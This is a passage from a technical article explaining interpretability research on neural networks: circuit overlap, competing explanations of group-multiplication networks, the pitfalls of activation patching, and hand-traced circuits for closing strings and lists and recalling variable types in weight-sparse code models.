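- A **fixed-loss pruning graph** keeps the highest-ranked components needed to stay below a chosen loss, and is the closest to Gao and colleagues' circuits.

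They then compared circuits from a dense model and a 75%-sparse one. They measured overlap as the number of items two lists share, divided by the number that appear in either. Two lists of ten heads each, with eight in common, score 8/12, or about 0.67.

| Top ten items compared | Correct proofs | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads, ties broken by a fixed order | 0.666 | 0.554 |
| Attention heads, ties broken at random | 0.028 | 0.027 |
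| Groups of connections | 0.163 | 0.142 |
| Groups of connections drawn at random, weighted by score | 0.155 | 0.137 |

The high overlap between heads was mostly an artefact of how the program broke ties. It ranked heads by the number of selected connections passing through them, and many heads tied. When it always broke ties in the same order, it tended to pick the same heads in both models. The overlap between groups of connections did not depend on this rule, but it was barely higher than chance.

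A high overlap score may mean little without a random baseline. Groups of connections extracted repeatedly from a single model had overlaps of 0.78 to 0.80, but random selections of the same size scored 0.75 to 0.77 at 75% sparsity.

Low overlap does not prove that the algorithms differ, either. A head's number is an arbitrary label, so separately trained models can carry out the same step in differently numbered heads. In one example, Sheng and Fu found that the dense and sparse models used different components to follow a similar path from reading the proof to choosing the tactic.

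Circuit size was much more stable. Sheng and Fu compared the circuit sizes of models that had received three kinds of preparation before a final stage of reinforcement learning. The models' ranking by size stayed the same when they extracted the core circuits again, and when they changed how the other two kinds of circuit represented queries and keys. They point out that this does not establish that the extractions recovered the same components, so circuit size can be reproducible even when the circuit itself is not.

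### Two algorithms for combining permutations

Different research teams can also find different algorithms in the same kind of network. The best-known dispute concerns small networks that learn to combine permutations, or rearrangements of a list. The 120 permutations of five items form what mathematicians call a group, and applying one after another always gives a permutation, called their product. A network with one hidden layer receives two permutations and learns to identify their product almost perfectly.

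Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that these networks multiply matrices. A representation of a group assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each element a, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two elements. Hours on a clock, for example, correspond to rotations, and adding hours corresponds to rotating twice. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

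1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) for the two inputs.
2. Multiply them in the hidden layer to get ρ(ab).
3. For each possible answer c, multiply ρ(ab) by the matrix that reverses c, and add up the diagonal of the result. This sum is largest when c = ab, because the matrices then cancel.

The evidence for this algorithm looked strong. In the main network, two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the 120 output scores. Chughtai and colleagues found the expected matrices in the weights and hidden activations, and removing what would be noise under this algorithm did not hurt performance. Networks trained with different seeds used different representations, but all seemed to follow the same three steps.

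Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that most neurons received only a few distinct input values, which depended on the permutation's coset. A coset here is a set of permutations that share a property, such as moving the item in position 5 to position 1.

A single neuron can test whether the product of two permutations moves the item in position 5 to position 1. The permutation applied first moves that item to some position k and adds 2k − 6 to the neuron's total. The other permutation moves the item in some position j to position 1 and adds 6 − 2j. The total is 2(k − j), which is zero exactly when j = k, so that the item goes from position 5 to position 1. A network that performs this test for all 25 pairs of positions can identify the product without multiplying any matrices.

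Stander and colleagues found no matrix multiplication in their networks, except in the simplest case, where each matrix is a single number that records whether a permutation is even or odd. They argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted cosets equally well. They also tested a prediction that follows from their coset explanation but not from the matrix one. A hidden neuron outputs zero for both negative totals and true zeros, so replacing its activation function with the absolute value, which separates the two, should reduce the loss. The average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

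### How the dispute was resolved

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that Chughtai's team and Stander's team had both described the neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons worked together. Chughtai's team had not shown how the hidden layer could multiply matrices, and Stander's team had not accounted for many of the output weights.

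Wu and colleagues, who included Drori, found small sets of vectors that the matrices merely rearrange. For permutations of five items, the most common set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The network has at least one neuron for each pair of vectors b and b′, or 25 in all. Together, these neurons give each possible answer z, for inputs x and y, the score

score(z) = −Σ (b · M b′) × max(0, a · (b − b′))

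where the sum covers all pairs, a is a fixed vector, and M is the matrix for x⁻¹zy⁻¹. If z is the right answer, M leaves every vector unchanged. The dot product b · M b′ is then large only when b and b′ are the same vector, and in that case the other factor is zero. With a wrong answer, M moves some vectors onto others, so some large dot products have a positive factor. The minus sign turns these into penalties, and the right answer gets the highest score.

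This also explains why networks in the earlier work learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same dimension. Wu and colleagues found that the smallest suitable set has 5 vectors for the common representation and 10 for the rarer one, so complete circuits for them need 25 and 100 neurons respectively.

Interventions had not been enough to decide between the explanations. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network where the coset explanation could not be correct, and the results still supported it. They therefore set a harder test, requiring an explanation to make it possible to prove that the network is accurate in less time than it takes to try every input.

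To do this, they built an idealised network that followed an explanation exactly and calculated how far it scored the right answer above the wrong ones. They then calculated the most the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the lead was greater than this difference for a pair of inputs, the real network had to be right on that pair.

The test covered 100 networks trained on permutations of five items. The coset explanation gave a guaranteed minimum accuracy of 0% for every network. The new explanation gave a minimum of nearly 100% for about half of them and 0% for most of the others. Computing the new guarantee took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every input.

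A guarantee of 0% is only weak evidence against an explanation, because a proof may use bounds that are too cautious. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this about their coset proof. But in many of the networks where the proof failed, they found a real departure from their explanation, such as a vector *a* that varied between neurons. They claim to understand only about half of the networks.

The two original explanations are compatible, at least for the weights that connect one input to one neuron. Wu and colleagues proposed a form for these weights and proved that the weights have this form if and only if they satisfy both teams' descriptions. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) describes this result as unifying the two approaches.

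Later theory partly explains why training produces such neurons. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under simplifying assumptions, training drives each neuron towards a single representation. The neuron uses that representation in a simple way that matches the form of the weights Wu and colleagues found. However, the proof covers networks whose hidden neurons square their inputs, whereas all three teams studied networks that set negative totals to zero. It also does not explain the networks for which Wu and colleagues' proof failed.

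## Activation patching: testing what a node stands for

Two teams studied the same kind of neuron in the permutation networks and disagreed about what it did. Proofs helped settle that dispute, but researchers can't produce similar proofs for most language models, so they usually test one label at a time. In activation patching, the standard method, they change the labeled node in a way that should matter if the label is correct, then check whether the output changes as predicted.

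### From "this node matters" to "this node means X"

Ablation can show that a node matters but not why, because one activation may carry several kinds of information and ablation removes them all. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Its activations reflect that the text is English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablating a node could make the model answer incorrectly by removing any of this information.

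With patching, a researcher can change one property of the input and keep the others. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, while patching in activations from an Italian version of the original sentence changes only the language. If patching a node alters the answer in the first case but not the second, the node probably has something to do with the landmark.

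For a node that supposedly encodes the type of quotation mark, the procedure is:

1. Choose two inputs that differ only in that respect and have the same number of tokens, such as `print("hello` and `print('hello`.
2. Run the model on the double-quoted string and store its activations. This is the clean run.
3. Run it on the single-quoted string and record the output. This is the corrupted run, although nothing is wrong with the input.
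4. Run it on the single-quoted string again, but overwrite the node's activation with the stored one. This is the patched run.
5. Measure how far the output has moved towards that of the clean run.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, give the usual score:

score = [m(patched) − m(corrupted)] / [m(clean) − m(corrupted)]

Here m is the margin by which the model favours the clean run's answer, in this case the double mark. A score of 0 means the swap changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. The formula resembles Arora and colleagues' sufficiency score, with the corrupted run in place of the fully ablated network.

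An invented model shows how it works. Node L is 1 if the model has located an opening quotation mark and 0 otherwise. Nodes T and U are both 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one. The margin is

m = L × (3T + U)

which is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run.

| Nodes copied from the clean run | Margin | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4 | 0 |
| T | 2 | 0.75 |
| U | −2 | 0.25 |
| T and U | 4 | 1 |
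| L | −4 | 0 |

The scores fit the description of T and U as carrying the quote type, with T accounting for most of the effect. L scores 0 because it has the same value in both runs, but the task still depends on it. L is 0 on most text, so mean-ablating it would bring the margin close to 0 and reduce the model to roughly chance performance. Someone who had labelled L "quote type" because ablating it ruins performance would learn from the swap that the label is wrong.

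### Restoring an answer or destroying it

Denoising copies a node's clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether that node is enough to restore the answer. Noising does the reverse, copying corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the model still gives the same answer without the node's normal value.

Heimersheim and Nanda show the difference with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that receives both words raises the score for "Prize". The corrupted inputs are random English words. Noising finds every part of the circuit, because corrupting either word, the head or the neuron breaks the completion. Denoising one part at a time finds only the neuron, because restoring just the head leaves the neuron without "Peace".

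Patching the neuron alone succeeds because its stored activation already reflects what the head computed. A high denoising score therefore doesn't show that a node performs the computation. In the quotation-mark task, a node just before the output could score 1 by passing on a result that earlier nodes computed. Its correct label might then be "close with a double mark" instead of "the string opened with a double mark". To tell which label fits, a researcher would have to look at which token the node is active on and what feeds into it.

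The roles reverse when either of two nodes is enough, as in Chen and colleagues' OR gates, where only denoising finds both nodes. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score the quality of answers, uses noising by default to identify components that must stay intact, and denoising to identify those that can reverse the model's preference on their own.

In the quotation-mark task, each input has its own right answer, so one swap tests both directions. Moving the margin towards the double mark also moves it away from the single mark. When the corrupted input has no comparable answer, as with the random words, the two directions are separate experiments.

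### How a score can mislead

Heimersheim and Nanda generally favour the margin, but they warn that a patch can improve it just by damaging the model. In the invented example, setting L to zero during the corrupted run would make the two marks equally likely. The margin would rise from −4 to 0, giving a score of 0.5, even though the patch added no information about a double mark. They recommend also checking the scores of the individual answers, which would show whether the double mark had become more likely or the single mark less likely.

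Patching results also depend on how the researcher corrupts the input. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping a key word for a similar one with adding random noise to the numbers that represent it. When they studied how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, noise made the MLPs around layer 16 look more important than word swaps did, with a peak two to five times as high. On Wang and colleagues' two-name task, noise made one head appear harmful, although earlier work had found it helpful. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise gives the model inputs unlike any it normally processes, and they recommend word swaps. With either kind of corruption, patching heads individually and measuring the margin identified only one of the circuit's three Name Mover heads.

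### How Gao and colleagues used patching

For the three circuits they interpreted by hand, Gao and colleagues described the nodes in ordinary language and checked the descriptions with "manual activation patching experiments". In such a check, a person uses a description to predict what a swap will do, then runs the swap.

A good description of a node also lets us predict which swaps will have no effect. If a node encodes only the quote type, swapping its activation between `print("hello` and `print("world` should leave the output unchanged. If the output changes, the node encodes something that the description leaves out.

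Gao and colleagues describe these experiments in little more than the phrase quoted above. They do not report which inputs they paired, how many nodes they tested, how large an effect counted as success, or whether any description failed. They also do not say whether they ran the swaps in the pruned circuit or the full model, which matters because Drori found nodes that change role after pruning. They released the models and circuits, so others can run the swaps.

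In a related experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. In the sparse model, they chose a channel that seemed to encode the quote type and calculated how its activation would change if a double-quoted string were single-quoted. They then translated this change into the dense model and applied it at strengths from 0 (no change) to 1 (a full swap). The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar test, with a channel that seemed to indicate whether a line should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both results support these interpretations of the channels, but they also depend on how accurately the bridges translate.

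### What both inputs share

Patching cannot detect a node whose activation is the same in both runs, so it can miss an essential part of the algorithm. Gao and colleagues give the example of `set_or_string`, a task in which the model must follow a variable's name with `.add` or `+=`. In an invented pair, one input might begin with `items = set()` and the other with `items = ""`, with both ending in `items`.

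The variable's name changes from pair to pair but is the same within each pair. Suppose node N carries the name to the place where the model uses it to look up the variable's type. Patching N replaces `items` with `items`, so N's score is 0, even though the model could not find the right variable without N.

This becomes a bigger problem if patching decides which nodes belong in a circuit. A pruning search could give each deleted node its value from the other input in the pair, instead of freezing it at its average (mean ablation). It would then delete N, because the patched value still supplies the correct name. With mean ablation over general text, the name is lost unless the circuit includes N. Gao and colleagues report that patching made it substantially easier to get good scores in early experiments, but that the resulting circuits were "qualitatively unsatisfying". They chose mean ablation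 partly because it gives more complete circuits.

This does not conflict with their finding that resample ablation is harder to pass than mean ablation. Resampling and patching both use activations from another input, but patching uses one that matches more closely. The other input in a pair always contains the same variable name in the same place, which is rare in a randomly chosen text.

A different pair can reveal N. Both inputs could contain the same two definitions, `items = set()` and `label = ""`, but one would end with `items` and the other with `label`. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using several kinds of pairs, and varying everything the circuit is supposed to use when confirming it as a whole. But a researcher still has to know what to vary, and can't tell from an incomplete explanation what it omits.

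### Swaps that create a new pathway

A dense model may spread a concept over many neurons, so researchers often patch a direction (a weighted combination of neurons) and leave other combinations unchanged. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching a direction can make a concept appear to be in a part of the model that doesn't normally use it.

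Their toy network copies its input x to the output. Its three hidden nodes are h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x, and the output is 2h2 + h3. Only h3 carries x to the output, because h1 isn't connected to the output and h2 is always 0.

In a run with x = 1, the hidden nodes (h1, h2, h3) are (1, 0, 1), and in a run with x = 5 they are (5, 0, 5). Patching h3 from the second run into the first changes the output to 5, as it should, and patching h1 or h2 alone does nothing. We can also patch the sum h1 + h2, which is 1 in the first run and 5 in the second. To raise the sum to 5 without changing the difference between h1 and h2, the patch must add 2 to each. The hidden nodes become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The sum appears to carry the input only because the patch uses the variation in h1 to switch on h2.

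Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the two-name task. Some heads signal whether the repeated name comes first or second in the sentence, and the Name Movers use this signal to choose the other name. An MLP in layer 8 lies between them, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little. Makelov and colleagues searched automatically for a direction in this MLP that would change the answer when patched, and for another in the residual stream just after the MLP. They measured how much of the correct name's lead over the wrong name each patch removed. If a patch removes more than 100% of the lead, the wrong name scores higher on average.

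| What they patched | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

Patching all of the MLP's activations slightly increased the margin for the correct name. If the MLP normally carried the signal, this patch should have changed the answer too. Makelov and colleagues also found a misleading direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so finding such a direction is weak evidence about what the model learned.

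Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed the search method, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They object to the word "illusion" and argue that removing the disconnected part is an unreliable test. Even the correct direction, h3, has such a part, because raising h3 by 2 and lowering h2 by 1 leaves the output unchanged. When they removed it, patching the h3 direction gave an output of 1.8 instead of 5. Rescaling the remaining direction to length 1 restores the output to 5, but the same procedure also gives 5 for the misleading direction, so the test does not single out the wrong direction in this network.

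Wu, Geiger and colleagues also point out that patching the MLP direction made GPT-2 choose the wrong name in at most 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual-stream direction. They regard the MLP result as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that halving the margin is significant for one component, because several components often contribute to the same signal. They acknowledge that the MLP could contain two signals that normally cancel, but consider this less likely. Their strongest evidence is the result for the whole MLP, because it does not depend on splitting a direction into parts.

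This problem arises only with a combination of nodes, so Gao and colleagues avoid it when they patch a single node. That is an advantage of a model in which one node represents a recognisable concept. However, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that patching one node can also put a model into a state it never normally reaches. Suppose the activations of two nodes always lie within a circle of radius 1. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are possible, but copying the first value of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle.

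An unnatural activation is harmless if its difference from natural ones doesn't affect later layers, but dangerous if it activates a hidden pathway that happens to produce the output the researcher predicted. Grant and colleagues found unnatural activations with three common methods, though they stress that this doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong. They reduced the problem by penalising patched activations that are too far from natural ones, which they describe as an initial solution.

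### Labels that hold only on some texts

A label can also fail because the researcher looked at too narrow a range of text. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) describes this problem in BERT, an earlier language model from Google. The researchers chose neurons from its final layer and read the sentences that activated each one most strongly in several large collections. For neuron 221, the top sentences in one collection included questions about the meaning of songs. Those in other collections, including one of sentences from books, suggested different interpretations. A survey, *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), reports an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets.

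Some neurons may be less prone to this. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons that promote one specific next token should behave more consistently, and checks them on varied texts. The paper acknowledges that the problem could still arise if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text.

Patching has the same weakness as the activation reading that Bolukbasi and colleagues did. If a node encodes quote type in short print statements and something else in other code, swapping its activations between print statements will confirm the first meaning but never reveal the second. Gao and colleagues therefore examined some nodes on the full range of their pretraining text and found that some had a single meaning there and others did not. Their best example is a node whose activation is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted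 ones and close to zero elsewhere, but they say they picked it for its clarity.

### Which errors each check catches

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching over ablation in most situations, while Gao and colleagues use mean ablation to decide what belongs in a circuit. Mean ablation is better at finding parts missing from a circuit that both inputs in a pair use in the same way, such as L or N. Patching changes only the information that a label mentions, so it is better for finding wrong labels.

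Patching in the full model can also reveal a node that works only because of ablation, such as the backup node R, which switched on when mean ablation froze Q. In the full model, R is 0 for both kinds of string, so swapping its value between them has no effect.

Swapping activations can separate two rules that agree on every sentence in the dataset, such as Drori's pronoun rules. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", a researcher could replace the activations that carry the gender of "leo" with those for a female name and leave those for "mia" unchanged. A model that matches the pronoun to the first name's gender should switch from "him" to "her", while one that chooses the opposite of the second name's gender should still predict "him". Mean ablation on the original sentences never creates this conflict.

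## Three circuits interpreted by hand

Patching tests one node's label at a time. Researchers who claim to know the algorithm also have to combine the labels into a procedure and check that it predicts what the model does. Gao and colleagues attempted this for three of their 20 tasks: closing a string, closing a list, and recalling whether a variable holds a set or a string. They picked circuits that looked simple from two models and spent about a day on each circuit.

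### Closing a string

The quotation-mark circuit uses two neurons in the first MLP layer and one attention head in layer 10. Its inputs are two residual channels that record the opening token: channel 207 for `("` and channel 205 for `('`. (The numbers only identify the channels.) One neuron responds to the double mark and the other to the single mark, and both write to the same two channels:

- Channel 985 is positive for either mark, so it shows where the quotation mark is. Gao and colleagues call it the "quote detector".
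- Channel 460 is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. They call it the "quote type classifier".

The attention head computes its key from channel 985 and its value from channel 460. Its attention pattern therefore depends on whether a token contains a quotation mark, and the information it copies depends on the type of mark.

We can trace `print("hello` through the circuit with invented numbers. Suppose both channels are 1 at the token `("` and 0 elsewhere, the key is 5 times the quote detector, and the query at the last token is 1. The head computes its attention weights by raising e to the power of each query-key product and dividing each result by their sum.

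| Token | Quote detector | Quote type | Query × key | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `print` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7% |
| `("` | 1 | 1 | 5 | 98.7% |
| `hello` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7% |

The weighted average of the quote types is 0.99. The head writes this to channel 83 at the last token, where a positive number favours `")`. If the string opened with `('`, the quote type would be −1, so the head would write −0.99, which would favour `')`.

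The words inside the string make no difference as long as they contain no quotation marks, but the string's length matters a little. With 50 more tokens in the string, the attention weight on `("` would fall to 74% and the head would write 0.74. This is still positive, so the model would favour the correct mark, but by a smaller margin.

The circuit's 12 nodes and 9 edges break down as follows, going by the labels on the researchers' diagram:

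| Step | Nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise each kind of mark | 2 reads, 2 neurons | 2 |
| Record that there is a mark, and its type | 2 writes | 4 |
| Find the mark from the last token | 1 read, 1 key, 1 query | 1 |
| Copy its type | 1 read, 1 value, 1 write | 2 |

The query has no edge because the researchers treat it as a constant. They checked this on all the pretraining text, not just the task. Fixing the query at one value raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token (a nat is the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms), compared with 0.000147 when they set it to zero. Using a constant therefore avoids about 82% of the increase caused by zeroing the query. The query's small variations seem to have some use on other kinds of code, but they are unlikely to matter for this explanation.

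Gao and colleagues write that they are "confident" the model closes strings this way on the task's examples.

### Closing a list

In the second task, the model must close a flat list such as `[5, 3` with `]` and a nested one such as `[[5, 3` with `]]`. A programmer would probably keep a counter that goes up by one at each opening bracket and down by one at each closing bracket. According to Gao and colleagues, the model instead does something cruder:

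1. The token `[` writes to three residual channels, and a value channel in layer 2 adds them up. The result is positive at every opening bracket.
2. An attention head averages this value over all the tokens so far. Its query is close to zero, so every product of query and key is too, and every token gets about the same weight. The head writes the average to channel 1249, which the researchers label "nesting depth".
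3. Another head, in layer 4, turns the average into a yes-or-no answer. If the average is high enough, the head writes a positive number to channel 1079, and the model predicts `]]`.

The last step works because this model has attention sinks, which the model in the string task lacks. A sink is a learned constant that the head includes in the total when it computes its attention weights. It takes up attention but contributes no value. If there are n tokens, each with the same product p of query and key, and the sink is s, the share of attention that goes to actual tokens is

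n × e^p / (e^s + n × e^p)

When p is well below s, almost all the attention goes to the sink and the head writes almost nothing, while a p well above s sends almost all the attention to the tokens. The query comes from channel 1249, so p rises with the average.

This algorithm has a weakness that a counter would not. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that p is 200 times the average and s is 30.

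| Input | Tokens | Opening brackets | Average | p | Attention on tokens | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 20 | 0.05% | `]`, correct |
| Nested list | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 40 | nearly 100% | `]]`, correct |
| Longer nested list | 20 | 2 | 0.10 | 20 | 0.09% | `]`, wrong |
| Flat list after a stray bracket | 12 | 2 | 0.17 | 33 | 99.7% | `]]`, wrong |

The longer nested list has the same average as the short flat one, because 2/20 equals 1/10. A different threshold can't fix this, since the second head can't distinguish the two inputs. The stray bracket causes the opposite mistake because the average includes every opening bracket in the text, even those outside the list.

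Gao and colleagues found both failures. When they put the comment `# Don't get distracted: [` above a flat list of five numbers, the model closed the list with `]]`. They also gave the model nested lists of up to about 70 elements. On the longer ones, it wrongly predicted `]`, and the probability of the correct answer fell along with the activation of channel 1249.

These mistakes are the best evidence in the three case studies that someone understands the model's algorithm. A model that counted properly could also score well on the task's own examples, but it wouldn't make these mistakes. Gao and colleagues also ran the long lists through the unpruned model, so that failure can't be a side effect of ablation. This check matters because Drori, in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, found nodes that did one thing in a pruned circuit and another in the intact model.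 For the stray bracket, Gao and colleagues write only that they fooled "the model", so it's unclear whether they tested the unpruned model there too.

A model might fail on long lists for other reasons, such as having seen few of them in training or having trouble attending to a distant bracket. The close match with channel 1249 makes averaging the more likely cause. A further test would be to put a long comment with no brackets before a short nested list. If the model averages over the whole text, the comment should cause the same mistake, even though the list is short and the brackets are nearby. The researchers do not report this test.

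A later version of the paper adds that dense models of similar capability also fail on long lists. Gao and colleagues conclude that the weakness is not specific to weight-sparse models. However, nobody traced the circuit in the dense models, which could fail for a reason other than averaging. The result still shows that studying a sparse model can help researchers find a mistake that dense models also make.

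The failures also show that "nesting depth" is a loose label for channel 1249. As described, the algorithm never subtracts closing brackets, so in `[[1, 2], [3, 4` it would count three opening brackets even though the depth is two. The channel holds something closer to the proportion of tokens that are opening brackets, which tracks depth only when the inputs have similar lengths and contain no other lists. The researchers acknowledge more generally that some of their nodes carry information in the size of the activation. One node in this task has distinct levels for text outside any list, inside a flat list and inside a nested list, so saying when it is active isn't enough to explain it.

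They describe themselves as "reasonably confident" in the three steps.

### Merging parts that do the same job

The bracket diagram, with 7 nodes and 4 edges, is smaller than the quotation-mark circuit, but the counts are not comparable because Gao and colleagues simplified the bracket circuit in a way that the pruning search cannot. The search can only keep or delete each node. They also looked for parts that seemed to do the same job, deleted one, and multiplied the activation of another to compensate.

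They did this in two places. They merged attention layer 3's contribution to channel 1249 into layer 2's. One layer 3 head repeats the layer 2 computation and another copies its result, so the two layers seem to amplify the same signal. They also removed 48 neurons in the last MLP layer, which read channel 1079 and help produce the final scores, and scaled up that channel instead.

They warn that this kind of merging can hide superposition. An invented example shows how. Suppose a model stores two quantities, d and e, across two nodes:

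- A = d + e
- B = d − e

A later part of the model adds the nodes to get A + B = 2d. If e is always 0 on the task's examples, A and B both equal d. A researcher could delete B, double A, and get the right answer every time. The diagram would then show one node that stands for d. In other text, d and e might both be 1, making A 2 and B 0, so the intact model would get 2 and the simplified version would get 4. The simplified diagram hides the fact that A also depends on e.

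To rule this out, the researcher can check whether B is predictable from A on all kinds of text. That was the purpose of replacing layer 3's output with a linear function of layer 2's, and Gao and colleagues made a similar replacement for the last MLP. The constant query in the string task is the same kind of check, so the three results can go side by side:

| Simplification | Rise in loss | Rise when set to zero | Ratio |
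|---|---|---|---|
| Constant query (strings) | 0.000026 | 0.000147 | 18% |
| Layer 3 as a linear function of layer 2 (lists) | 0.0007 | 0.004 | 18% |
| Last MLP as a linear function (lists) | 0.000058 | 0.000269 | 22% |

In each case, the simplification does about a fifth as much damage as setting the activation to zero. Gao and colleagues call the 0.0007 "comparatively negligible", but it is almost five times the damage from zeroing the query in the string task, although that task used a different model.

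An average over all text can also hide a large error in a few places. A rise of 0.0007 could mean that every token becomes very slightly harder to predict, or that the loss rises by 0.7 on one token in a thousand, which would halve the probability of the correct token there. The researchers do not break the figure down by type of code, so it is unclear whether the error is concentrated inside lists.

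Zero is also a weak baseline. Setting an activation to zero removes its average as well as its variation, and a linear function can restore the average without using layer 2. If freezing layer 3's output at its average raised the loss by only 0.0007, the check would not be evidence of redundancy. The researchers do not report that comparison, but the redundancy is probably real, because the two layers are closely correlated across the pretraining text as well as on the task.

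### Recalling a variable's type

In the third task, the code sets a variable, `current`, to either `set()` or `""`. When `current` appears later, the model must follow it with `.add` if it is a set or `+=` if it is a string.

This is harder than finding a quotation mark because the variable's name is on one token, `current`, and its type is on another, `set()` or `""`. When the model reaches the second `current`, it can match the name to the first `current`, but that token doesn't contain the type.

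From inspecting the circuit, Gao and colleagues believe that the model solves this in two steps:

1. A head in layer 4 attends to recent tokens. At `set()` or `""`, it finds `current` just before and copies the name there, so that one token now carries both the name and the type.
2. At the second `current`, a head in layer 6 uses the name as its query. The same name is now part of the key at `set()` or `""`, so the head attends to that token and copies the type to the end of the text.

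The researchers present this as a partial interpretation, an example of what can still be learned when a circuit does not separate neatly into a few nodes with clear meanings. In its summary, OpenAI similarly describes its explanations of the more complicated circuits as partial but "predictive of model behavior". The researchers report such predictions for the bracket task but not for this one.

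Correct answers on this task are weak evidence for the two-step account. In this version, the variable is always called `current`, so a model could ignore the name and look for the last `set()` or `""`. That rule would give the right answer on any example where no other variable is set to either value. The case for the two-step account therefore rests on what the researchers saw in the circuit.

A stronger test would be to define two variables, such as `current = set()` and `label = ""`, and then prompt the model for the type of `current`. Matching by name should give `.add`, while looking for the most recent type would give `+=`. The first step might also fail on `current = other = set()`, where the name nearest to `set()` is `other`, and a head that attends to recent tokens could copy that name instead of `current`. If the model makes more mistakes on code like this, that would support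 the explanation in the same way that the long lists supported the bracket algorithm.

### The edges that the explanations leave out

For each circuit, Gao and colleagues also counted all the edges that connect its main parts to the rest of the network. They did this because they hope researchers will eventually read circuits directly from a model's weights, without choosing a task first. That should be easier when each part has fewer edges.

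| Circuit | Stated confidence | Parts counted | Edges touching them | Understandable without task data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strings | "confident" | 2 neurons, 1 query-key pair, 1 value channel | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 | They are optimistic |
| Lists | "reasonably confident" | 6 channels | 283 | Probably difficult |
| Variable type | "believe"; partial account | 4 query-key pairs, 3 value channels | 100 | Possibly difficult |

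The count of 283 edges excludes another 1,217 that belong to the 11 attention channels and 48 neurons the researchers merged away. Including them brings the total for lists to 1,500, compared with 4 in the simplified diagram.

The researchers are more confident in their account of the list circuit than of the variable-type one, even though the list circuit's main parts have nearly three times as many edges. This is probably because they could test their account of lists by predicting mistakes.

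Many of the 32 unused edges in the string circuit may carry nothing when the model closes a string, so omitting them does not necessarily leave a gap in the explanation of how it does so. But each edge gives a part a way to receive other inputs or affect other outputs on different code. Someone who knows only 9 of the 41 edges can explain what these parts do during this task, but may know little about what they do elsewhere.

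Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, looked at some of these other edges. They set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed on general Python code. A language model then wrote short rules to describe those places. To score a rule, they kept the weight at zero everywhere except where the rule applied, and measured how much of the lost performance came back. They call this share the recovery. They then did the opposite, restoring the weight only where the rule did not apply, and call that share the inverse. The score is

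score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

A good rule has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to at most half of all positions.

The double-quote neuron has four nonzero input weights, but the string circuit uses only one of them. Some of the others matter in dictionaries or in docstrings, the explanatory notes programmers write inside functions. One has no useful description, with a score of 0.00. For one of the single-quote neuron's weights, the best rule concerned quoted items in a list and scored only 0.34.

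These results are fairly encouraging for the original labels. Most of the extra inputs still involve quotation marks, so the neurons don't seem to have an unrelated second function. But they respond in more situations than the circuit diagram shows, and some of their inputs remain unexplained.

The wider range of inputs matters for `print("it's late`, the string whose apostrophe can distinguish "match the opening mark" from "repeat the most recent mark". The string task doesn't include this case because it uses only the tokens `("` and `('`. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's rules for the single-quote neuron cover other tokens that contain a single quotation mark. If the apostrophe in "it's" activates the neuron as strongly as `('` would, the two marks will have equal keys and opposite types. With the invented numbers used earlier, the attention head would divide its attention equally between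 them and write 0, leaving the model with no preference. If the apostrophe does not activate the neuron, the model should close the string correctly. Gao and colleagues do not report which happens, so even their most complete explanation does not settle how the model would close this string.

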